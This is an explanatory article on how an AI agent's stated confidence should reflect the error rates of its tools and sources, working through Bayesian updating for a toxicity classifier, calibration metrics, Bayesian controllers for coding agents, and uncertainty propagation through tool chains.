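# How an AI agent's stated confidence should reflect the reliability of its tools and sources

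## What an agent's confidence should measure, and how tool errors enter it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and calls tools before it answers. A tool is anything outside the model that returns a result to it, such as a calculator, a code interpreter, a classifier or a search engine. Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. Any of these sources can supply false information, so an agent that relies on them must decide how much their known or estimated error rates should affect its stated confidence.

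An agent's final confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers call this verbalized confidence when the model states it as a number or a phrase. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in RAG, describes a function that takes a query and the retrieved passages and returns an answer with a confidence between 0 and 100%. The function has no separate input for a passage's error rate, so the model has to rely on its training for that information unless the query or passages include it.

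In a toxicology example, a user asks an agent whether a compound is toxic. The agent sends the compound's structure to a classifier, which returns "toxic", fetches a web page about the compound, and answers with a numerical confidence. Similar agents exist. *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) describes one that received the registry number of cashmeran, a synthetic musk, ran a series of toxicity predictors on it, and drew on the scientific literature and regulatory statements for a report. Agentic-Tx, the agent in *TxGemma* (2025), makes up to eight tool calls per question, including toxicity predictions and searches of PubMed and Wikipedia. *ToxPipe* (Combs, Saddler and colleagues, 2026) describes language models connected to experimental and predicted data on more than a million chemicals, government toxicology reports and a PubMed search. It reports no clear benefit over GPT-5.5 alone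 in how many expert-written assertions the answers covered.

### What one positive result is worth

Suppose that the classifier flags 90% of toxic compounds (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of harmless ones (its specificity), and that 10% of the compounds people ask about are toxic (the base rate). When the classifier flags one of these compounds, the probability that it is toxic is about 33%, so the agent should not report the 90% sensitivity as its confidence.

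Counting shows why that is wrong. Of 1,000 such compounds, 100 are toxic, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 180 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the 270 flagged compounds, 90 are toxic, so the probability that this compound is toxic is one third.

The 90% figure is the chance of a positive result when the compound is toxic, not the chance that the compound is toxic when the result is positive. *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria* makes the same point about patients. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from people whose disease status is already known, but a clinician has only the test result, and the chance that a patient with that result has the disease depends strongly on how probable the disease was beforehand.

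The likelihood ratio separates the tool's contribution from the base rate. It states how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a positive result it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. As *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, explains, its components do not depend on prevalence. Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

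The prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.5 gives 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. For a negative result, the ratio is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.1 / 0.8, or one eighth, and the probability of toxicity falls to about 1.4%. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), multiplication becomes addition: −2.20 + 1.50 = −0.70, up to rounding. This makes it easier to combine several independent reports.

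After the positive result, the more probable answer is still "not toxic", with a confidence of two thirds. A careful user may send the compound for testing anyway, because missing a poison is worse than running a needless test. That decision depends on how bad each mistake would be as well as on the probability, so the agent has no reason to inflate the probability of toxicity it reports.

An agent should doubt the base rate as much as it doubts the classifier. If half of the compounds in question were toxic, the same positive result would justify 82% confidence. The base rate would be higher if users asked only about compounds that already look dangerous, and the agent can't learn whether they do from the classifier's documentation.

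Real toxicity classifiers give results close to the invented ones. *An assessment of mutagenicity of chemical substances by (quantitative) structure–activity relationship* (Honma, 2020) describes a challenge in which vendors used 17 tools to predict Ames test results for 12,140 chemicals without seeing the laboratory results. The Ames test uses bacteria to detect whether a substance causes mutations. About 14% of the chemicals were positive. Across the three phases of the challenge, the tools' average sensitivity was 57–58% and their average specificity was 78–84%. On average, 31–41% of positive predictions and about 92% of negative predictions were correct.

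A single accuracy figure would hide all this. Uesawa (2024), in *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, points out that a program calling every compound in the challenge negative would be 85.5% accurate, even though it would never detect a mutagen. The real tools averaged only 75–80%. It is therefore best to state reliability, meaning how often a tool or source is right, as separate error rates for each true state.

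Those rates also vary with the kind of compound. *AmesNet* (Umansky, Woods and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants in a second challenge averaged a sensitivity of 0.46 on compounds unlike their training data. It also cites DeepAmes, a model with a sensitivity of 0.87 but a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of only 0.52. These imply a specificity of 0.17 and a likelihood ratio of about 1.05, so a positive result from DeepAmes is almost no evidence. The model from the researchers' own company had a sensitivity of 0.72 and a balanced accuracy of 0.81, which imply a likelihood ratio of about 7. An agent that compared the two models by sensitivity would trust DeepAmes more, even though its positive results are much weaker evidence.

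### Where the error gets in

A classifier's published error rate assumes that it received the right structure and that someone recorded its output correctly. Neither is guaranteed when an agent runs the classifier. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions for an accurate tool output: the input is accurate, the context is correct and sufficient, and the tool itself makes no error. Even when all three hold, the agent's model can misread the result.

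An agent might give a tool the wrong input, such as the identifier of a neighbouring compound. Malformed inputs usually trigger an error message, as Sun and colleagues note, but a well-formed request about the wrong substance returns a normal-looking but irrelevant result. Missing context is harder to notice. The cashmeran agent also predicted hormone disruption for the substances into which cashmeran breaks down, and the predicted hazard fell rapidly. A prediction for cashmeran alone could have been correct and still have misled anyone asking about exposure over time. Sensitivity and specificity describe only the tool's own error.

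Agents often misread tool output in runs that fail. For *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed 170 failed runs and marked the first failure in each from which the agent did not recover. That failure was misinterpreted tool output in 20.5% to 34.1% of runs, depending on the group of tasks, and an invalid tool call in 0% to 2.2%. "Invalid" covers malformed calls and missing arguments, but a valid call about the wrong compound would not count. *AgentAtlas* (2026) separates calls to the right tool with a wrong identifier or parameter from misread output or evidence. Some of the *AgentRx* runs came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The sample also contains no successful runs, so the shares are not error rates per tool call.

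Suppose that, in the example, the model reverses one in twenty classifier results when it reads them. The chance that a toxic compound ends up as "toxic" in the agent's reasoning then drops from 0.90 to 0.86, and for a harmless compound it rises from 0.20 to 0.23. The likelihood ratio falls from 4.5 to about 3.7, and the posterior from 33% to 29%. The agent's confidence should therefore reflect the error rate of the whole path from the question to the result as the model understood it.

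The weakest part of that path differs between tools. For calculators, the inventory of failures by Sun and colleagues lists only input errors, either bad syntax or the wrong content. Nearly all the doubt about a sum is about whether the agent set up the right calculation and had the right numbers. Classifiers can be wrong even when their input is correct, often without any sign, though developers can measure their error rate. Some give no prediction when a compound lies outside the range they were built for. In the challenge that Honma describes, the tools gave a prediction for about 90% of compounds on average.

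The claim that a compound is toxic comes from the retrieved document, not the search engine, so a search that works perfectly can still return a false claim. The search itself fails when it returns pages on another sense of an ambiguous query, or when its database lacks the page that matters. Liu and colleagues sort retrieved passages into those that support the correct answer, those that support a wrong one, those on the right topic that do not settle the question, and irrelevant ones. Such labels require the answer key, which the agent lacks. In principle, the web page in the example has a likelihood ratio like the classifier's, which is how much more often such a page would call a compound toxic if it is toxic than if it is harmless, but in practice somebody has to guess that ratio.

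The model's own uncertainty alone cannot reveal these errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026; a survey built on a core of 120 papers) treats tool and environment errors as a separate source of uncertainty because noise in a returned result does not come from the model's parameters, so methods that examine only the model cannot account for it.

### Scoring the number the agent states

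An agent's confidence is calibrated if a fraction p of all the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Three common measures reward different things.

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Zero is best. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method looks better.
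- **The Brier score** is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better.
- **AUROC** is the chance that a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counting half. It runs from 0.5 for a useless ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and it ignores the size of the numbers.

The toxicity example shows how they can differ. Suppose three agents each estimate the probability of toxicity for many compounds, with the base rate and error rates above. The first agent ignores the classifier. The second takes "90% sensitivity" to mean that a compound is 90% likely to be toxic after a positive result and 10% likely after a negative one. The third applies Bayes' rule.

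| Agent | Stated after a positive | Stated after a negative | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the classifier | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Misuses the 90% figure | 90% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.162 | 0.85 |
| Applies Bayes' rule | 33% | 1.4% | 0 | 0.070 | 0.85 |

The agent that ignores its tool is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help tell compounds apart. This is a known weakness of using calibration as the sole target, and Lin and colleagues describe the general case, a predictor that always states the average success rate. The agent that misuses the sensitivity figure ranks compounds exactly as well as the Bayesian one, but its Brier score is worse than if it had never called the classifier. The base rate contributes 0.090 to every agent's score. For the agent that misuses the sensitivity figure, the classifier's information subtracts 0.020, but misstating that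 information adds 0.092.

An agent can even rank its answers perfectly while its stated confidence is far from its accuracy. Suppose it gives ten answers, four of them correct, with 97% confidence in each correct answer and 92% in each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, all the answers fall into the top one, where average confidence is 94% and accuracy is 40%, so the ECE is 0.54. The Brier score is 0.51. A 95% cutoff would separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, but a user who didn't know to apply it and took the numbers at face value would expect about nine correct answers and get four.

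Errors of that size occur in practice. Liu and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four question sets with retrieved passages. The average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and the retriever. AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.68, so the models' confidence was also weak at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Results from models this small can't be assumed to hold for the strongest current systems.

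### Four answers

A good final confidence should thus be calibrated and also use what the tools reveal, and researchers have proposed four ways to produce one. The first is to compute it from each tool's error rates, as with the one third above. Lin and colleagues cite Papamarkou and colleagues for the view that the whole agent should combine probabilities coherently in this way, and found no agent system in their core set of papers that does so. Proponents of the second approach object that one probability cannot distinguish a well-tested tool from an untested one, so they keep ignorance as a separate quantity. One of the Ames predictors that Honma describes already combines its evidence with Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows some belief to stay uncommitted. The third approach trains the model until its stated confidence matches how often it is right, without explicit calculation. The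 fourth treats the full run of thoughts, tool calls and results as the unit and fits a confidence to the recorded successes and failures of earlier runs. Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether language models use reliability information when they have it, and whether several reports are independent or repeat a single observation. The approaches also differ in how much they need somebody to know a tool's error rates, and in how badly they perform when those rates do not hold for the compound at hand.

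## The case for computing confidence from each tool's error rates

In the toxicity example, Bayes' rule turned one classifier result into a probability of one third. Supporters of the computed approach want an agent to apply the same rule to every result it receives. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for this in *Position*. They would leave the language model unchanged and treat it as a black box whose outputs are evidence. A separate program, the controller, keeps a probability for the current question, updates it after each tool call and chooses the next step.

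They put the calculation outside the model for two reasons. First, a language model's built-in probabilities are for the next piece of text. A model can give its next word a high probability when the answer is doubtful, or split the probability between two wordings of an answer that is almost certainly right. Second, pretrained models often break rules of Bayesian updating. For example, the order in which evidence arrives can change their predictions when it shouldn't.

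### A controller for a coding assistant

The paper's main worked example is an assistant that writes a Python function from a plain-language description. One component writes candidate code, another retrieves similar examples, a safety checker flags risky passages, and a test runner checks whether the code works. The unknown quantity, y, is 1 if the candidate passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any.

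The controller starts with a prior probability that y = 1, such as the success rate on earlier tasks. It picks a component, pays the cost of calling it and receives a message, z. Each component i has an observation model, p_i(z | y), which gives the probability of that message for good code and for bad code. (For the toxicity classifier, sensitivity and specificity are the whole observation model.) The controller then updates its belief:

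new belief in y ∝ old belief in y × p_i(z | y)^α_i

The exponent α_i is a reliability weight. When it equals 1, the update is Bayes' rule. After the update, the controller either makes another call or returns the code.

Unlike a classifier that returns one of two labels, a written code review can take so many forms that nobody can tabulate the probability of each. Papamarkou and colleagues therefore suggest that developers collect past messages with their outcomes, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the message, and divide its prediction by the prior.

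Suppose a third of the flagged compounds in the records were toxic, compared with 10% of all the compounds. A flag then raised the odds of toxicity from 1:9 to 1:2. Dividing the new odds by the old gives 4.5, the same likelihood ratio that we got from sensitivity and specificity. Without this division, the controller would count the base rate again with every message.

*Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026) raises the same problem for probabilities that come straight from a language model. When a model is asked whether a job applicant is qualified, its answer already includes an unknown base rate. Amin supposes that about half the candidates in online discussions of hiring are qualified, compared with 5–10% of real applicants. The probability alone also doesn't show how much the next piece of evidence should change it. Amin instead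 asks the model how probable the evidence would be for a qualified candidate and for an unqualified one, and supplies the base rate separately.

### Adding up the reports

Let T mean that the compound is toxic, E₁ that the classifier flagged it, and E₂ that the web page lists it as toxic. By Bayes' rule, P(T | E₁, E₂) is proportional to P(T) × P(E₁, E₂ | T). If the two reports are independent once the true state is fixed, the last term splits into P(E₁ | T) × P(E₂ | T). The same holds for harmless compounds. Dividing the expression for "toxic" by the one for "harmless" cancels the constant of proportionality and leaves

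posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

where LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two reports. Taking logarithms gives a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂

Each further independent report adds one more term, and the order of the terms makes no difference.

Suppose the page comes from a source that is right 80% of the time, for toxic and harmless compounds alike. The page's likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds of toxicity become 1/9 × 4.5 × 4 = 2, or a probability of 67%. In log-odds, the sum is −2.20 + 1.50 + 1.39 = 0.69. The page changes the agent's best answer from "not toxic", based on the classifier's result alone, to "toxic", with a confidence of two thirds in each case. If the page had listed the compound as harmless, its log-odds term would have been −1.39, and the probability of toxicity would have fallen to 11%.

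The ratio of 4 assumes that the agent reads the page correctly. Suppose it reverses the page's claim 5% of the time. What reaches the agent's reasoning is right if the page is right and the agent reads it correctly, or if the page is wrong and the agent's misreading happens to undo the error:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

The ratio falls to 0.77 / 0.23, about 3.35, and the posterior to about 63%. If the agent also misreads the classifier's output at the same rate, the classifier's ratio falls from 4.5 to about 3.7 and the posterior to 58%.

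Misreading weakens evidence from good sources more than evidence from mediocre ones. A source that is right 99% of the time has a ratio of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99, but if the agent misreads it 5% of the time, the ratio falls to about 16. Even with a perfect source, the ratio could not exceed 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. An agent that reads carelessly therefore gains little from finding a better source.

### Reliability known from only a few tests

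In practice, a source's true reliability, r, has to be estimated from its record. Suppose someone has checked ten of its claims and found eight right and two wrong. The Beta distribution is a standard way to describe what this record implies about r. Its density is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1), and its mean is a / (a + b). Starting from a = b = 1 treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Each correct claim then adds 1 to a, and each wrong one adds 1 to b.

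After the ten checks, a = 9 and b = 3, so the probability that the next claim is right is 9/12, or 75%. The page's likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 4, and the probability of toxicity is 60% instead of 67% (ignoring misreading). If the checker scored each claim as the agent had read it, the 75% already accounts for misreading, so the agent should not adjust for it again.

After ten checks, there is a 90% chance that the source's true reliability lies between 53% and 92%. With 800 right and 200 wrong, the range would shrink to 78–82%. For a single report, though, only the mean affects the posterior, so a source with an estimated reliability of 75% justifies the same confidence whether the estimate comes from ten checks or thousands.

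The width starts to matter with a second report. Suppose the same source makes two separate claims that the compound is toxic, and its errors are independent given its reliability. The combined ratio is the mean of r² divided by the mean of (1 − r)², which is (9 × 10) / (3 × 4) = 7.5. This is lower than the 9 we would get by multiplying 3 by 3, because the source may be unreliable, and an unreliable source is likely to be wrong both times.

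Developers already use this model. In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) built and tested a version of the coding assistant. For each checker, they counted how many of n correct programs it passed and estimated its pass rate as (passes + 1) / (n + 2), which is the mean of the same Beta distribution. They did the same for wrong programs, so each checker had separate error rates for correct and wrong programs. *Bench2Robust* (2026) keeps a Beta distribution for each pair of tool and error type and puts the mean into the model's instructions. However, this mean is the chance that an agent still completes the task after that error, not the chance that a tool's result is true.

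### When another call is worth its cost

The controller makes another call only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty for making it. Suppose a program confirmed as correct is worth 100 units, running the full tests carries a penalty of 60, and the current candidate has a 50% chance of passing. Testing it now would yield 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10 on average, so giving up, which yields 0, is better.

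Suppose a quick review passes 90% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. The candidate has a 60% chance of passing, which would raise its probability of being correct to 75% and make the full tests worth 15. A fail would lower the probability to 12.5%, and the controller would give up. The review is therefore worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 on average, and the controller should run it if it costs less than 9.

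If the candidate had started with a 95% chance of being correct, the same review would have no value, because even a fail would leave that chance at 73% and the controller would still run the full tests. The value of a report depends on both the tool's error rates and whether the report could change the next step.

Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues tested this rule with programs from six language models on nine sets of coding tasks. The Bayesian controllers did best when the full tests cost about as much as a correct program was worth, or more. At moderate costs, running the public tests (the sample tests that come with a problem) first and the full tests only after a pass did as well or slightly better. When the full tests cost very little, running them on every program was best. The calculation helped most when several imperfect checkers each provided some evidence and none was conclusive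 alone.

They also used the controller's Bayesian probability as a confidence score for a coding agent that the controller did not steer, built on the open model gpt-oss-20b. They evaluated the scores by the prediction rejection ratio, which is higher when wrong programs receive the lowest scores. The ratio averaged 0.866 for the Bayesian probability, 0.801 for the probability that the model assigned to its own text, and 0.795 for the plain share of successful tool calls. All of the Bayesian probability's average advantage over the plain share came from hard problems, where the ratios were 0.911 and 0.747. On medium problems, the plain share did slightly better.

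These results support the claim that error rates help to rank answers. They do not show that the confidence scores are calibrated, because the measure, like AUROC, ignores the size of the scores. The researchers also estimated the error rates on tasks from the same benchmarks used for testing, an advantage that an agent in ordinary use may not have.

Amin applied the approach to hiring, setting the cost of a phone screen at $150, a wasted interview at $2,500 and a hiring mistake at $40,000. If the mistake is rejecting a qualified candidate, an interview is worth its cost when the candidate has more than about a 6% chance of being qualified. On 1,000 résumés, the method cut total costs by 34% compared with the best single language model. Amin attributes 51% of that saving to combining five models and 43% to updating in sequence, so the 34% does not measure the benefit of Bayes' rule alone.

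### Wrong observation models, and tempering

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that the controller's probability is only as reliable as its observation models. Messages vary with context, some sources word them strategically, and a model fitted to last year's tasks may be wrong for this year's. They also concede that repeated calls can return correlated evidence, in which case the sum above counts the same information more than once.

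In the coding experiments, the observation model for one checker changed greatly between task sets. The checker was a small language model that read each program and returned "pass" or "fail". On a set of bug-fixing tasks, its pass rate was at least 70 percentage points higher for correct programs than for wrong ones, whichever model had written them. On medium-difficulty problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, it passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong programs about 10 percentage points more often than the correct ones. If the controller had used the same error rates for this checker on both sets, its confidence would have been wrong on at least one of them.

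The main remedy for both weaknesses is likelihood tempering, which means setting the exponent α below 1. In log-odds, this multiplies each report's contribution:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + α₁ log LR₁ + α₂ log LR₂

If the agent tempers only the web page, with α = 0.5, the page's ratio drops from 4 to 2 and the probability of toxicity from 67% to 50%. If it tempers both reports with α = 0.5, the probability is 32%. That would be about right if the page only repeated the classifier's result, which alone justified 33%, but much too low if the two reports were independent. Developers can't tell from the formula which case applies, so they have to choose α from outcomes on earlier tasks.

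Tempering also cannot fix every error, because α is positive and so can weaken a report but never reverse its direction. When the reviewer passes wrong programs more often than correct ones, a pass should slightly lower the controller's probability that the program is correct. An observation model with the right pass rates lowers it automatically, while tempering a model with the wrong rates only makes the mistake smaller.

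Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting the weights from each component's cumulative log-loss, a penalty that grows as its predictions get worse. In their formula, the penalty also grows with the number of calls. A component that gave the true outcome about 90% probability on each of 100 calls would have a penalty of about 10. One that gave it 50% on each of five calls would have a penalty of about 3.5, and so would receive more weight. Dividing the penalty by the number of calls would fix this.

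In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested the tempered sum on forecasting events from web searches, where no measured error rates existed for the search results. Murphy had a language model rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each set of results would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, and used the ratio of the two ratings as the likelihood ratio. On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117, which was better than ignoring the searches (0.136) but worse than letting the language model revise its own probability alongside a written summary of the evidence (0.088). The model's own updating was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.083 compared with 0.103 for the likelihood-ratio method.

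The best exponents in that experiment ranged from 0 to 0.35, where an exponent of 0 means ignoring the ratings. Murphy chose the exponents using the same 80 questions, which should have favoured the explicit calculation, but it still did worse. This is strong evidence against feeding guessed likelihoods into Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence against the rule itself, because nobody has to guess the likelihoods for a toxicity classifier with a published sensitivity and specificity.

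The position paper also proposes safeguards. Developers can refit the observation models as new outcomes arrive and pool dependent reports more cautiously. The controller can decline to answer, or pass the case to a person, when its probability rests on fragile evidence. Calculating the exact value of every possible sequence of calls would often take too much computation, so the paper accepts approximations that look only one step ahead.

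### Alternatives to a separate controller

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss other ways to run an agent under uncertainty, including reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn high rewards and does not require explicit probabilities. They accept that this can produce good decisions, but argue that an explicit belief helps when a system must decide whether information is worth obtaining, abstain, or call in an expert. An explicit belief is also useful for stating confidence, because an agent trained only on rewards could learn exactly when to call the classifier and still have no probability of toxicity to report.

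Another option is to make the language model itself Bayesian. In the strict sense, this means keeping a probability distribution over the model's billions of parameters and averaging its predictions over that distribution. According to the paper, this would take too much computation without a major breakthrough, and even a fully Bayesian model would leave open which tool to call and how bad a mistake would be.

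A less demanding version trains a model to imitate Bayesian answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an assistant recommends one of three flights and learns a user's preferences over five rounds. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian calculation agreed with that calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% when it was trained on the users' true choices and 33% by chance. In the standard version, users always chose the flight that suited them best, so the evidence contained no errors. Agreement fell when the researchers made three of the choices random. The experiment shows that a model can learn to update from error-free evidence, which is easier than discounting a source that is wrong one time in five.

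The most common practice is to prompt the model and let it manage its own tools. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence that such agents do worse without an explicit probability calculation, especially on short tasks where mistakes do little harm. It predicts that a controller will become more necessary as tasks get longer, stakes rise and tools multiply. Prompted agents are already known to handle unreliable tools poorly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that 14 models adopted corrupted web-search results 68% of the time on average, and that reliability labels helped only partly.

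Newer results weaken the case for doing the arithmetic outside the model. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models on invented protein-classification problems with a known correct posterior. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code execution, they also came close on problems that have no exact formula. The researchers conclude that separate programs for updating beliefs may already be unnecessary.

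If they are right, an agent could do the toxicity calculation itself in a few lines of code. It would then not need a controller, but it would still need the numbers that go into the calculation. In the protein problems, the researchers fixed the prior and the probability of every observation in advance. Someone who asks about a real compound has to find the base rate, the classifier's error rates for compounds of that kind, and an estimate of how often the web page's source is right.

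## Carrying uncertainty through a chain of tool calls

Bayes' rule combines separate reports about one claim. Agents also call tools in sequence, using one tool's output as the next tool's input, so an early error carries into later results. A calculator is the simplest tool in such a chain because it adds almost no error of its own.

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) sets out the standard rule for this case in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), part of its *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*. Each input has a standard uncertainty u, which is the standard deviation of the values it could reasonably have. If y = f(x₁, …, x_N) and the inputs are independent, then

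u²(y) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² × u²(xᵢ)

The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ measures how much a small change in the input xᵢ changes the result. When the formula only multiplies and divides, the rule simplifies to adding the squares of the relative uncertainties.

Suppose an agent looks up a sample's mass (500 g, with an uncertainty of 2%) and volume (200 cm³, with an uncertainty of 3%) and uses a calculator to find the density. The result is 2.50 g/cm³, with a relative uncertainty of √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 3.6%, which is 0.09 g/cm³. If the calculator rounds to two decimal places, the rounding contributes an uncertainty of only 0.003 g/cm³, which doesn't visibly change the total.

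The agent can convert this uncertainty into a confidence when the user asks a yes/no question, such as whether the density is above 2.40. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 2.40 is 1.1 standard deviations below the estimate, so the agent should be about 87% confident that the density is above 2.40. An agent that considered only the calculator's error rate would report almost 100% confidence.

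The 3.6% also depends on the errors being independent. If the mass and volume errors always rose and fell together, they would partly cancel in the division and leave 1%. If they always moved in opposite directions, the uncertainty would be 5%, and the agent's confidence would drop to 79%. JCGM gives the example of ten 1,000-ohm resistors that a laboratory calibrates against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, the resistors have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, but treating their errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm.

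The rule treats the formula as a straight line near the estimates. For strongly curved formulas, JCGM's newer introduction, *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), refers readers to the Monte Carlo method, which draws many random values for the inputs and repeats the calculation with each set. An agent with a code interpreter can do this in a few lines. Neither method accounts for the possibility that the agent looked up the wrong sample, unless someone includes it in the model.

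### Adding the tool's entropy to the answer's

*Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible outcomes, because a written answer has no standard deviation. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and a 50/50 split has 1 bit.

They describe a run by four variables: the question x, the tool call a, the tool's result z and the final answer y. The probability of a run splits into three factors:

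p(y, z, a | x) = p(a | x) × p(z | a) × p(y | z, x)

The model writes a call, the tool returns a result, and the model answers from the question and the result. The last factor leaves out a because the researchers assume that the call has no further influence on the answer once the model has the result. Writing the entropy of the whole run in two ways and rearranging gives

H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | y, a)

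The three positive terms are the uncertainty about the call given the question, about the result given the call, and about the answer given the result. Together they measure the uncertainty about the whole run. Different runs can end in the same answer, so the two negative terms subtract the uncertainty about the result and the call that remains once the answer is known.

For example, suppose a classifier considers three species of iris equally likely, and the user only wants to know whether a flower is one particular species. The classifier's entropy is 1.58 bits. A "no" has a probability of two thirds and leaves two equally likely species, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits. Subtracting this from the classifier's entropy gives 0.92 bits, the entropy of a yes/no answer with probabilities of one third and two thirds.

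The negative terms are hard to calculate because they depend on the probability of what produced the answer, given the answer. Calculating that probability for a call with Bayes' rule requires the total probability of the answer, which is a sum over every text the model could have written as a call. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy say that similar reasoning applies to the tool's result. That part looks easier than they suggest for a classifier with two labels, since each call has only two possible results to sum over, but it would be much harder for a search over a large collection of documents. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tried training models to estimate both terms from 30 questions, but the estimates were too noisy to help much.

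Their alternative is the strong tool approximation, which drops three of the five terms:

uncertainty ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

It rests on two conditions. The answer and the tool's result must be so closely linked that each nearly determines the other, which makes H(z | y, a) close to zero. The question must also contain everything the model needs to write the call. The answer then gives no further information about the call, so the two terms for the call cancel. "Strong" therefore describes how much the question depends on the tool, and even an inaccurate tool can meet both conditions.

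### What the experiments found

To test the approximation, Lymperopoulos and Sarathy needed questions that a model could not answer without a tool. They generated synthetic flowers and patients from two well-known datasets, one of iris measurements and one of diabetes records, and used GPT-4o to write a question about each flower or patient. A typical diabetes question lists a patient's glucose level, blood pressure and other details, and asks which of two treatments is appropriate. The right treatment depends on whether the patient has diabetes.

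The researchers simulated the classifier, which chose a class at random on half the cases and gave the correct class a high probability on the other half. They evaluated three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 120 questions from each set.

Another test of the method used 150 yes/no questions from the BoolQ dataset. A search component scored the five closest Wikipedia passages, turned the scores into probabilities, and used them to draw one passage for the model to read. The entropy of those probabilities replaced the tool's entropy.

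The table shows the AUROC of three uncertainty scores. Every answer entropy in it is semantic, which means it is calculated over groups of answers with the same meaning.

| Questions | Model | Answer + tool | Answer only | Tool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Llama 3 8B | 0.845 | 0.615 | 0.806 |
| Iris | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.642 | 0.692 |
| Iris | Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.667 | 0.753 |
| Diabetes | Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.663 | 0.642 |
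| Diabetes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.515 | 0.664 |
| Diabetes | Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.516 | 0.781 |
| BoolQ with retrieval | Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.570 | 0.629 |
| BoolQ with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.662 | 0.635 |
| BoolQ with retrieval | Mistral 7B | 0.668 | 0.502 | 0.667 |

The sum is the best of the three scores in every row, and in most rows it beats the answer's entropy by a wide margin. It often beats the tool's entropy by only a little, and for Mistral on the diabetes questions, the tool's entropy alone does almost as well as the sum. With so few questions, differences of a hundredth or two mean little.

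The gains were smaller with retrieval, where the approximation's conditions fit less well because a model may already know the answer to a general question or may have to reason from the passage to reach it. For Mistral, the entropy of the answer's exact wording reached 0.711 without any information about the search, better than every score in its row.

### Where added entropy goes wrong

The method requires access to the tool's probabilities, and those probabilities must be well calibrated. The simulated classifier met both requirements, because its entropy was high exactly when it was guessing. A real toxicity classifier might give "toxic" a score of 99% for a harmless compound. That score contributes only 0.08 bits, however often the classifier's 99% scores are wrong. An agent that knew the classifier's measured error rates could first calculate the one-third probability of toxicity from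 the earlier example. The entropy would then be 0.92 bits, which is a much better warning.

The entropy of a search has the same weakness. It is low when one passage fits the question far better than the others, even if that passage is false.

The sum also can't be used directly as a confidence level. Suppose the probability of toxicity is one third and the model reverses the result 5% of the time. The two entropies are 0.92 and 0.29 bits. Their sum is about 1.2 bits, but a yes/no answer can have at most 1. The excess comes from the dropped term H(z | y, a), which isn't zero when the model sometimes misreads the result. The experiments don't show how to convert the sum into a probability, because they report only AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

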